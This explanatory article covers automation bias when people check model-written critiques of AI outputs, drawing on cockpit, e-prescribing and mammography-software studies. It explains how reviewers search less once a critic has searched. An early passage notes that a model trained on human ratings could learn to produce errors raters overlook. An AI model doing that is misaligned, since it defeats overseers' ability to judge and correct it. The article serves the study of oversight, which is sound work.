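# Automation bias in human checking of model-written critiques

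## What are model-written critiques, and what is automation bias?

A model-written critique is a list of flaws in an AI output, written by a language model for the person judging that output. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching and checking for oneself. Psychologists described the bias in the 1990s in studies of simulated cockpits. AI developers began testing critiques as an aid to human judges in the early 2020s. Automation bias is a concern with critiques because a reviewer who starts from one may check each listed flaw properly but then look less hard for flaws it omits.

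### Why people rate AI outputs

Developers depend on people to judge a language model's outputs when they train it, test the finished model and monitor it in use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main method for shaping a model's behaviour after its first training on text, people rate or compare outputs, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output they preferred. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight of AI "bottoms out in human judgement".

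The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis for governments, calls positive human feedback "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour". The flaw matters more as outputs get harder to judge. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the example of a codebase, in which a person will struggle to spot every bug. Suppose a model writes a program with a bug that the rater does not notice. The program gets the same rating as one without the bug, or a better rating if its explanation reads well. Because people tend to miss the same sorts of thing, a model can learn over many rounds of training to produce the errors that its raters overlook, whereas random misses would mostly add noise.

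The volume of AI-written work makes this worse. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report using AI to write at least 75% of their new code. They think this quantity may overwhelm human review long before the code gets too hard for experts to understand.

Scalable oversight is the general name for methods that help people judge AI outputs they could not judge reliably alone. Usage of the term varies a little. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Amodei and others on making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, and a 2022 paper by Bowman and others on overseeing systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. A reviewer may lack the attention to read ten thousand lines of ordinary code by evening, or the skill to check an unfamiliar cryptographic protocol.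 Critiques could in principle help with either problem.

### How a critique is supposed to help

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) describe an early version of the idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. A model, here called the critic, reads a question and an answer, then writes a comment that names a flaw in the answer. A person then decides whether the comment is valid and helpful. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues explicitly assume that evaluating the assistance is simpler than evaluating the original work. In their example, "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs".

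Suppose a 400-line program crashes when a user uploads an empty file. To find the bug alone, a reviewer has to think of empty files, along with hundreds of other things that might go wrong. If the critic comments that line 212 divides by the number of rows, which is zero for an empty file, the reviewer can check this in a minute by reading a few lines.

A critique only helps a reviewer find the flaws it lists, and critics miss some. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even their large models had relevant knowledge about an answer's flaws that their critiques left out. Their human reviewers still found more flaws with critiques than without.

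Outsiders do not know how much AI developers use this kind of help. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI assistance for human evaluators has limited reliability so far, and note that developers have not disclosed how much they use it to train today's most advanced models. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Automation bias, its two kinds of error, and anchoring

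The usual definition of automation bias comes from Mosier and colleagues, who studied pilots. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) quotes their definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. In code review, a reviewer would show automation bias by working through the critic's comments and approving the remaining lines without reading them.

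Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. For example, a critique does not mention that a program writes passwords to a log file, and a reviewer who would have noticed this without the critique approves the program. A commission error is acting on a machine's incorrect claim or verdict, such as when the critic reports a bug in a function that works and the reviewer sends the function back for repair.

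Anchoring is a related bias, in which a final judgement stays too close to the first value or suggestion seen. A critique grades a security hole as minor, say, and a reviewer who would have called it critical settles on moderate. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, trace the idea to Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 work, which showed that even an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. When the judgement is itself a number, researchers can measure the pull as the weight of advice:

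weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. A reviewer who first grades a flaw's severity 8 out of 10, then sees the critic's grade of 3 and settles on 5, has given the advice a weight of (5 − 8) / (3 − 8), or 0.6.

Some movement towards advice is sensible, and giving it a weight of about one half is generally reasonable if it is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts on estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts gave the software's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, and their accuracy improved on average. A shift towards the machine's answer is therefore weak evidence of a problem until one knows whether the machine was right. To measure automation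 bias, the researchers counted only cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct estimate.

Current descriptions of automation bias remain close to the original. Bengio and colleagues describe people who rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. They cite evidence of both omission and commission errors in aviation and monitoring work, and of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. They add that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a figure from a cockpit study may not apply to code review.

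In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested emissions figures, presented as AI output, against tables from company reports. People corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. Reviewing a critique is usually similar, because agreeing with a comment takes a moment, while adding a missing flaw means finding it and writing it up.

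### Counting the flaws that an assisted reviewer finds

Whether a critique helps, and by how much, depends on a few rates. Critic recall, r, is the share of real flaws that the critic flags. The acceptance rate, a, is the share of correctly flagged flaws that the reviewer keeps. The unflagged rate, u, is the share of flaws missed by the critic that the assisted reviewer still finds. Then:

share of flaws found by the assisted reviewer = r·a + (1 − r)·u

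The term r·a covers the flaws on the critic's list, and (1 − r)·u covers the flaws missing from it. The baseline is the unaided rate, h, which is the share of flaws that a reviewer finds without a critique.

Suppose a program has 5 flaws, the critic flags 3 of them, and the reviewer alone finds half. Suppose also that the reviewer keeps all 3 correct flags, so a = 1.

| Arrangement | Flaws found, out of 5 |
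|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 2.5 |
| Critic alone | 3 |
| Reviewer keeps the 3 and searches no further (u = 0) | 3 |
| Reviewer keeps the 3 and searches the rest as well as before (u = 0.5) | 4 |

Most experiments found that people did better with the machine than without it. In the example, even a reviewer who stops searching altogether does better with the critique, finding 3 flaws instead of 2.5. The same is true whenever r·a is larger than h, however little the reviewer searches the rest of the program. Comparing results with and without the critique therefore shows whether it helped, but very little about the reviewer's own search.

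To see what the person contributes, one has to compare the assisted reviewer with the critic alone. Here the reviewer who stops searching adds nothing: 3 flaws against 3. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, press for a test of this kind, asking whether oversight methods outperform "simple deference to the model under evaluation". That is a real hurdle. They summarise a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in content creation. (Among the studies from 2022–23 taken by themselves, there was no clear effect in either direction.)

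The formula is a little unfair to the reviewer because it counts only real flaws. It omits the useful work of a person who finds no new bugs but rejects four false alarms. It also omits the four commission errors a person makes by accepting them all. Studies therefore need to report false alarms separately.

The most demanding test compares a reviewer who reads the critique first with a critic and reviewer who work independently. In the independent case, the critic writes its list, the reviewer searches the program without seeing it, and someone merges the results, which yields 4 flaws in the example. If reading the critique first reduces the total to 3, automation bias accounts for the missing flaw, even though the assisted reviewer still finds more flaws than an unaided one.

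Shi and colleagues measured something close to this with 416 raters and 3,957 safety-relevant questions. Committees of three unaided people were right 62.5% of the time, and one of the models was right 65.3% of the time. Picking the right answer whenever either source had it would have scored 78.0%, which is the ceiling for combining them. With two forms of AI assistance, the committees scored 61.7% and 64.5%, far below that ceiling. On questions that the model got wrong, human accuracy fell from about 36% to about 21% with either form of help, though these observational comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the drop. The ceiling is also harder to reach with answers than with flaws, because a person has to choose between two conflicting answers but can combine two lists of bugs after checking them.

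### Does the assisted reviewer search less well?

Everything now turns on u. The central question is whether u is lower than the reviewer's unaided rate on those same flaws.

The words "those same flaws" matter because the flaws that a critic misses may be the hard ones. In the program with 5 flaws, suppose that an unaided reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each of the 3 that the critic flags but only a 20% chance of finding each of the other 2. The reviewer alone would still find 2.5 flaws on average, but the critic and reviewer working independently would together find 3.4 instead of 4. A u of 0.2 would therefore not be a sign of bias, even though it is well below the overall h of 0.5. Some overlap between the flaws that critics and reviewers miss is likely in practice, because Shi and colleagues found that people and models tend to err on the same questions, although less so than two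 models do.

In a sound experiment, researchers therefore choose in advance which problems the machine will miss, and compare people with and without the machine on those problems. Skitka did this with 80 students in a flight simulator. Each student had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and half had an automated aid that announced all but six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. In the terms above, the unaided rate on the six events was 97% and u was 59%. Yet the aided group did better across all 100 events, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7, so anyone who looked only at the total would have concluded that the aid was a success.

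The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues provides all three rates. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for invented patients on a simulated computer system. Each case included one dangerous prescription as a seeded flaw, which is a known flaw that researchers insert to measure detection. Students missed 49.1% of the dangerous prescriptions with no alerts, 8.3% when the system correctly flagged the danger, and 77.8% when it failed to, so h is about 51%, a about 92% and u about 22%. Whenever the system missed the real danger, it also raised a false alarm about a safe drug, so distraction as well as the missing alert may have lowered u.

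If those rates held for a critic that flags 60% of flaws, as in the five-flaw program, the assisted reviewer would find about 64%. That is well above the 51% a reviewer would find alone, but barely above the critic's own 60%, and below the 75% the same reviewer would find by searching the unflagged part as carefully as before. If the critic's recall fell below about 41%, the assisted reviewer would find fewer flaws than a reviewer with no critique. The true threshold could well be lower, since people who learn that a critic misses most flaws may go back to searching for themselves.

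## Why do people search less once a machine has searched?

People do not always resume their own search when a machine misses a lot. In one experiment from the early 1990s, people working with an automated routine that missed nearly half of the faults kept overlooking faults themselves for well over an hour. Psychologists have several explanations. People may turn their attention to other work, assume that nothing is wrong when the machine reports nothing, be swayed by the first answer they see, or feel that further searching is not worth the effort. These explanations give different predictions about when a reviewer will still search well after reading a critique.

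### Experiments in simulated cockpits

In 1999, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the flight-simulator experiment with 80 students under the title *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* The students with the automated aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, even though Skitka had told them that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, while the gauges and the map were always accurate. The scoring was lenient, since a student who pressed the wrong button still got credit for noticing the event.

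The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, or about 65%, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students without the aid received no such instructions, so there is no comparison figure for them.

Students who used the aid underestimated it on average, so too high an opinion of it does not explain these errors. Their average guess was that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They also did not obviously spend the spare attention on something else. Throughout each flight, students had to keep a symbol over a moving target with a joystick, and those with the aid did this no better than those without. The two groups also reported equal effort.

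Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the researchers' explanations. People take mental shortcuts, and relying on an aid that is usually right is an easy one. People also put in less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and feel less responsible for a shared task. They may treat a computer as a member of the group. Or they may defer to it as an authority that knows more than they do. In Skitka's questionnaires, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and commission errors (0.66), which gives some support to the explanation about responsibility. But they answered after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than why they did it.

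The stakes were low, since the students took part for course credit and a gauge that nobody reset returned to a safe reading after ten seconds. A motivated professional might do better, although pilots have also followed false alerts in simulators.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) used two experiments to test whether it matters how constant a machine's failure rate is. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first of them. Twenty-four adults flew a simulated aircraft, doing the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The routine fixed most of them, and the person had to catch the rest.

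For some participants, the routine's performance was constant, at either 14 of the 16 malfunctions caught in every block or 9 of the 16. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. On average, the routine missed the same number of malfunctions for the constant and varying groups. All participants knew that the routine was imperfect and that they had to supervise it, but the researchers also told them to focus on the manual tasks.

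The two conditions did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in each of the eleven that followed. After the fourth block, people with the varying routine were catching over 80% of the malfunctions left to them, while people with a constant routine continued to catch only a small share. The researchers switched the routine off for the last two blocks. The people who had worked with a constant routine improved, but they did not catch up with the other group.

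To explain this, Parasuraman and colleagues drew on Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms a fixed view of a device at the first encounter and each similar encounter confirms it. The view is less likely to become fixed when the routine keeps changing.

With the constant routine, people who had to catch 7 malfunctions per block were not significantly more alert than people who had to catch 2. The experiment had only 24 participants in four groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. If the result holds up, a critic with mediocre but steady recall could make reviewers about as inattentive as a good critic would.

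In the second 1993 experiment, watching the gauges was the only task, and people caught the routine's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or varied. A reviewer has no joystick to handle either, but does have to verify the critique. Someone with an hour to review a program and fifteen comments to verify has to divide the hour between the comments and the rest of the code.

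### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed this research and proposed that omission and commission errors both depend on how people allocate attention. In their account, people vary in their readiness to monitor less, which they call complacency potential. It depends on traits of the person, such as their attitude to technology, and of the machine, such as how reliable and consistent it has been. This readiness does little harm when someone has time for every task, but when tasks compete, the person pays less attention to the one the machine already covers.

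Once a machine has searched, people pay less attention to the raw information behind its output. They may not look at it, or they may look without taking it in. A reviewer might never open a file that has no comments, or might scroll through it and register nothing. Failing to take in what they see would help explain how people can obey a wrong alert when a gauge that contradicts it is in plain view.

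As long as the machine is right, an inattentive person does as well as a careful one, and is probably faster. Inattention shows up as an omission or commission error only when the machine is wrong.

A long run without bad consequences makes people monitor a machine even less, a process known as learned carelessness. Noticing a failure makes them monitor it more, but they don't get this correction if the machine's failures are hard to notice.

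This account fits the 1993 finding that people with a single task monitored well, but it fits Skitka's tracking results less well. If students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, and it did not. The tracking score may have been too coarse to show an improvement, or perhaps the students paid less attention overall, which would be consistent with social loafing.

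Inattention also does not explain every commission error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the bias. In the weak form, people follow a machine's cue, or the absence of one, without consulting easily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, they follow it even though they are aware of that evidence. A reviewer who skips the unflagged half of a program shows the weak form, which the attentional account covers. A reviewer who reads a function, can see that it works, and still accepts the critic's claim that it has a bug shows the strong form, despite having paid attention.

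### Compliance, reliance and missing feedback

To work out which machine errors make people more careful, researchers separate two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on what the machine flags, and reliance is searching less carefully where it flags nothing. A reviewer complies by accepting a critic's comment on line 212, and relies by skimming lines 213 to 400 because the critic left no comments there.

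Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), after an experiment in which students used a warning indicator to help them look for a visual signal. The students partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but they kept responding to worthless ones until the end. Worthless warnings were especially hard to ignore when the indicator was part of the display the students were judging. A comment attached to a line of code is placed similarly.

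In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer reasoned that people ought to base compliance on how often a flag is right, and reliance on how often the absence of a flag is right. So false alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. If a critic keeps reporting bugs in code that works, reviewers should stop trusting its bug reports, but they have little new reason to search the unflagged lines harder.

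*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested these predictions with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a target centred while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of trials. One group worked without an aid, and another had an aid that was never wrong. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One of these aids gave only false alarms when it was wrong, and the other made only misses.

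| Aid | Time to respond to a correct alarm | How often students went along with the aid's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0.41 seconds | – |
| False alarms only | 1.69 seconds | 35% |
| Misses only | 0.37 seconds | 5% |

As predicted, misses reduced students' reliance on the aid but not their compliance with it. Students whose aid missed failures still responded to its alarms at once, but they also watched the gauge themselves. They caught about 95% of the failures that the aid missed, though watching the gauge made their tracking somewhat worse.

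False alarms did more damage than predicted. Students responded to real alarms much more slowly, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Their tracking also suffered while the aid was silent, which suggests they no longer trusted its silence either. Dixon and colleagues offer a few possible reasons, including that false alarms are so conspicuous that people come to see the machine as generally error-prone. A person can spot a false alarm immediately but may notice a miss late or never.

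A catch rate of 95% is much better than the poor monitoring that Parasuraman and colleagues saw with a constant routine. Feedback is one likely reason. Dixon and colleagues told students in advance which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed red after every wrong response. In Parasuraman's experiment, an undetected malfunction just corrected itself after ten seconds. The experiments also differed in other ways that limit the comparison. Dixon's aid missed 80% of failures, far more than the routine did, and the instructions gave both tasks equal priority. Still, the comparison suggests that people can keep searching alongside an unreliable machine if its misses are obvious to them.

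Reviewers of critiques rarely learn what the critic missed. A reviewer can discover a false alarm by reading the flagged line, but sees nothing unusual when the critic misses a real bug, which someone else may find months later. After a hundred reviews, a reviewer could know the critic's false-alarm rate quite well and still have only a vague, overly high estimate of its recall.

Developers can improve a critic and save reviewers time by removing its false alarms. But if those false alarms also kept reviewers wary when the critic flagged nothing, removing them could make reviewers search less, even though the critic misses as many flaws as before.

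### Anchoring

Under the attentional account, a person with a single task and enough time should judge well. Anchoring gives less reason for optimism, because the first suggestion can bias even a judgement that someone has thought about. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65. Rewards for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them and adjust it, but stop too soon.

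In a critique, anchoring most clearly applies to grades and scores. It could also affect how long people search, though this is more speculative. A reviewer who reads a list of three flaws may expect the program to have about three, and feel finished after confirming them. This assumes the reviewer treats the length of the list as an estimate of the total, when a sensible reviewer would treat it as a minimum. The wheel experiment does not test this assumption.

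### When is it reasonable to search less?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, see reduced searching largely as a choice, whereas the accounts so far mostly treat it as a failing. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they could gain by checking. In five studies, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the AI's explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. The researchers conclude that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make the AI's answer easy enough to check.

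A critique makes checking easier in this way, but only for the flaws it lists. Finding a missed flaw takes as much effort as before. If people respond to effort as Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest, we would expect reviewers to check the listed flaws fairly well but neglect to look for others.

In its simplest form, the choice comes down to an inequality. Further searching is worthwhile if

p × s × G > C

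where p is the chance that a flaw remains, s is the chance that the search would find it, G is the value of finding it, and C is the cost of the search.

A good critic lowers p, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose that 40% of answers contain a flaw, and that the critic flags 80% of the flawed answers and 10% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 400 are flawed and 600 are clean. The critic is silent on 80 of the flawed answers and 540 of the clean ones. The chance of a flaw in an answer that the critic has passed over is therefore 80 / 620, or 12.9%, against 40% before the critic looked. The general formula is

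chance of a flaw given silence = b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

where b is the share of answers with a flaw, r is the critic's recall (here the share of flawed answers that it flags), and f is the share of clean answers that it flags by mistake. If recall rises to 95%, the critic is silent on only 20 flawed answers, and the chance falls to 20 / 560, or 3.6%.

Suppose next that a careful search takes an hour and finds the flaw in half of the flawed answers.

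| Answers searched | Chance of a flaw | Hours of searching per flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, with no critic | 40% | 5 |
| Those that a critic with 80% recall passes over | 12.9% | about 16 |
| Those that a critic with 95% recall passes over | 3.6% | 56 |

If catching a flaw is worth ten hours of the reviewer's time, it makes sense to search every answer when there is no critic, and to skip answers in which either critic finds no flaw. If it is worth thirty hours, the reviewer should search when the weaker critic finds none, but not when the stronger one finds none. If the flaw could expose patients' records, the reviewer should probably search every time. It is therefore rational to search somewhat less after a critic has searched, and the bias is any reduction beyond that.

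The excess is hard to measure outside the laboratory, because reviewers seldom know p. It depends on the critic's recall, which is exactly what they get little feedback about. It also depends on s, and s may fall as well if the critic's misses are the harder flaws. (People searching medical images also tend to overlook targets more when they are rare, which would lower s further.)

The experiment with the constant routine offers one way to check whether people rely on the machine too much. A malfunction had a 12.5% chance of needing the person's help at the higher level of reliability and a 44% chance at the lower one. Someone weighing effort against benefit should have watched the gauges more closely at the lower level, yet the two groups did not differ significantly. The groups were small, but the result fits a fixed habit better than a deliberate weighing of effort and benefit.

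So far the example covers a critic that flags nothing in an answer. Long outputs are trickier because a critique may list several flaws but leave most of the output unflagged. Suppose half of all programs are careful work with one flaw on average, and half are sloppy work with six on average. The critic flags 60% of the flaws in either kind, and flaws occur independently within each kind. Before anyone sees the critique, the expected number of unflagged flaws is 1.4. If the critique lists three flaws, the program is probably sloppy, and the expected number rises to about 2.2. If it lists none, the number falls to about 0.5.

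If flaws tend to cluster in bad programs, a long list of them is a reason to search the rest of the program harder. But anchoring and limited attention would both lead a reviewer to search less, because after confirming a long list, the reviewer has less time left and may well feel that the work is done.

### Is complacency more than a label?

Human-factors researchers often call reduced monitoring "complacency", but some in the field dislike the word. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue in *Attention and Complacency* that a missed signal does not show that anyone was complacent. A person with several things to watch cannot watch them all continuously. Even someone who divided their attention perfectly would look away from a reliable instrument most of the time and would sometimes miss a brief fault. Before calling a person complacent, researchers need a standard for how often that person should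 have looked and evidence that they looked less often.

This is a fair criticism of any study that reports only missed faults. It partly applies to the 1992 experiment, where the researchers told people to focus on the other tasks. But people with the varying routine had the same displays, the same instructions and on average the same number of faults to catch. They caught far more of them, and there were no significant differences in tracking or fuel management. So people with the constant routine could probably have monitored better with little harm to their other tasks. This suggests that their monitoring fell short, even though the comparison doesn't fully define correct monitoring.

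In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) use complacency as their main example of an everyday idea that passes for a scientific one. They argue that researchers who invoke complacency replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into specifics they could measure. They also argue that the explanation resists falsification and that people easily stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover. An accident report that blames complacency for a pilot missing a warning is circular if the only sign of complacency is that the pilot missed the warning.

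Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to this and related criticism in 2008, defending the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that the concepts are falsifiable and that researchers can measure them separately from performance, through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. Because the reply defended these three concepts rather than complacency, it supports complacency only indirectly.

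Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave a more direct answer the same year in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. People in their experiment ran a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. For each diagnosis, the researchers worked out which readings a person would need to verify it, then recorded which of these the person opened. This is the kind of standard Moray and Inagaki asked for, and researchers can use it to detect poor checking even when the aid is right.

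Studies of critiques can avoid much of the dispute. Counts of the flaws found can show whether u is lower than the unaided rate on the same flaws, without anyone deciding whether the reviewer was complacent. Judging whether the drop is excessive does require a standard for how much the reviewer should have searched. One could base that standard on the critic's known recall and the harm a missed flaw would do, then compare it with a record of which unflagged files the reviewer opened and for how long.

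## What do readers of medical images miss when software marks suspicious spots?

People who screen for breast cancer with software miss more of the cancers it leaves unmarked than people who read the same images without it. In two comparisons, experienced staff's detection rates for these cancers were about 5 and 25 percentage points lower with the software. Software can still improve screening overall, as it did in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women.

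The person who reads a mammogram (a breast X-ray), often a radiologist, decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. Since the late 1990s, computer-aided detection (CAD) software has scanned the same images and marked suspicious spots. This is the closest older parallel to a critique that points at lines of code. In both cases, a person judges each place the machine marks and remains responsible for everything it did not mark.

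### How the software places its marks

CAD programs look mainly for masses and tiny specks of calcium. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that puts an asterisk on a possible mass and a triangle on possible calcium specks. The symbol is larger where the program rates cancer as more likely.

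Someone has to choose how suspicious a spot must look before the software marks it. Gilbert and colleagues chose settings meant to catch about 85% of masses and 98% of calcium specks, with about 2.5 false marks per woman. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so a reader checking 100 women's images would see about 250 false marks and perhaps one cancer.

Readers therefore have to dismiss nearly every mark, but an image without marks is quite reassuring. The software left 36% of the healthy women's images unmarked and missed only 6% of the cancers that the original screening had found. Readers thus have little reason to comply with the marks but fairly good reason to rely on their absence.

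Eight experienced readers in this study called back 82% of the women whose cancer had a correct mark and 15% of the other women with cancer. Most of this gap may come from how hard the cancers were to see rather than from the marks. The researchers included cancers that doctors diagnosed years after the mammogram, and many of these were probably invisible to both people and software at the time. To separate the two effects, researchers need readers to check the same mammograms without marks.

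### The same cancers with and without marks

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports such a comparison, though the researchers made it only as an afterthought. They gave 60 cases, half of them with cancer, to 20 people who read mammograms for British screening centres. Twelve were radiologists, and most of the others were radiographers trained to read the images. The researchers had picked cases in which the software did badly. Of the 30 cases with cancer, it marked the cancer correctly in 10, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9.

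The readers found so few cancers that the researchers wondered whether the cases were too hard. They recruited 19 other readers with similar experience to read the same cases without the software.

| Cancers | Called back, with software | Called back, without software |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |
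| All (30) | 52% | 68% |

The difficulty of the cases was only part of the explanation. Senior readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Excluding those six, readers with the software still called back only 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

The researchers planned the second group after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. The readers with software also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped them, and called back slightly fewer healthy women. Neither difference was statistically significant, but these readers may just have been more reluctant to call anyone back. If that reluctance caused the whole 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers, the missing marks could account for about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers.

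All 20 readers with the software had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed around 30% of cancers. Nobody told them that it would now miss two thirds. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer were distracting. This fits the idea that people get very little feedback about a machine's misses.

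Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations for the loss. Readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. A code reviewer could likewise dismiss an odd loop because the critic had not commented on it. Making reviewers look at every line would help with the first problem but not the second.

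In *CAD in mammography*, the same group (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed data from the earlier trial, in which 50 experienced readers had each read 180 cases with and without CAD, at least a week apart. The trial's investigators had found that CAD had no significant effect on the readers' decisions, whether or not the women had cancer. Alberdi and colleagues examined which spots each reader had written down, concentrating on 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. An expert had identified 82 visible signs of cancer in these cases.

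| Signs of cancer | Change in the share that readers noted when using CAD |
|---|---|
| Correctly marked (48) | +1.6 points |
| Not correctly marked (34) | −4.7 points |
| All (82) | −1.0 points (not significant) |

The overall figure is the weighted average of the other two, (48 × 1.6 − 34 × 4.7) / 82, or about −1.0. So the software affected readers, but a small gain and a larger loss nearly cancelled out. This is better evidence than the 2004 comparison because the same people read the cases with and without the software. It also suggests a much smaller loss, perhaps because the software missed fewer cancers in these cases, although the two studies counted different things. In an exploratory analysis of the correctly marked signs, the marks helped the less accurate readers, while the most accurate 10–20% seemed to do slightly worse with them.

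Alberdi and colleagues also found that in about 13.5% of correct decisions to call a woman back, the reader had missed the cancer and was suspicious of something else. A study of critiques that recorded only whether the reviewer rejected a flawed program could similarly count a missed bug as a found one, because a reviewer might reject the program over an imaginary bug on line 90 without finding the real one on line 212.

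Newer AI software is more accurate than the CAD of the 2000s, but readers can still miss cancers when they use it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three breast radiologists, two of them co-authors, read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. In a second session at least six weeks later, the radiologists also saw the AI's marks and scores.

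| | Women with cancer called back, out of 379 | Healthy women cleared, out of 379 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 307 | 255 |
| Radiologists with AI | 284 | 326 |
| AI alone | 261 | 364 |

With the AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had found before. Their rates of missed cancers and unnecessary callbacks were both between their own earlier rates and the AI's. If the two errors count equally, though few patients would see them that way, the radiologists improved from 562 correct decisions to 610, while the AI alone would have made 625.

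The individual readings support the idea that people take the absence of a mark as reassurance. With AI, readers changed a reading from suspicious to clear 168 times and from clear to suspicious only 6 times. Of the 168 changes, 111 were correct, and in the other 57 readers dismissed a real cancer. The AI session always came second, so practice or changed expectations may explain some of the difference. Average reading time also fell from 21 seconds to 13.

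### Laboratory experiments with students

Psychologists at the University of Warwick trained people with no medical background to search mammograms, because radiologists' time is scarce. In Kunar, Watson and colleagues' *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), these people missed fewer cancers when the software marked the cancers correctly. When the software marked the wrong place or left a cancer unmarked, they missed more cancers than they did without it.

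One possible remedy is to show marks only to people who ask for them. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with 20 volunteers, aged 19 on average, who each searched 1,000 images in each of two conditions. She had added a cancer to 100 of the images. Simulated software correctly marked 60 of these cancers, marked the wrong place for 20, and marked nothing for the other 20. In the automatic condition, the marks appeared with the image, while in the other, volunteers answered first and could then ask to see the marks.

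| | Automatic marks | Marks on request |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 26% | 32% |
| False alarms | 30% | 17% |

People asked for the marks on only 34% of images, which probably explains most of the difference. They did not see many of the correct marks that would have helped them, or many of the false ones that would have misled them. On cancers with no mark or a misplaced one, the number of misses did not differ significantly between the conditions. Making the marks optional therefore did not noticeably improve the search for what the software had missed. (In a second experiment, people who read first and then always saw the marks missed fewer cancers than people with automatic marks.)

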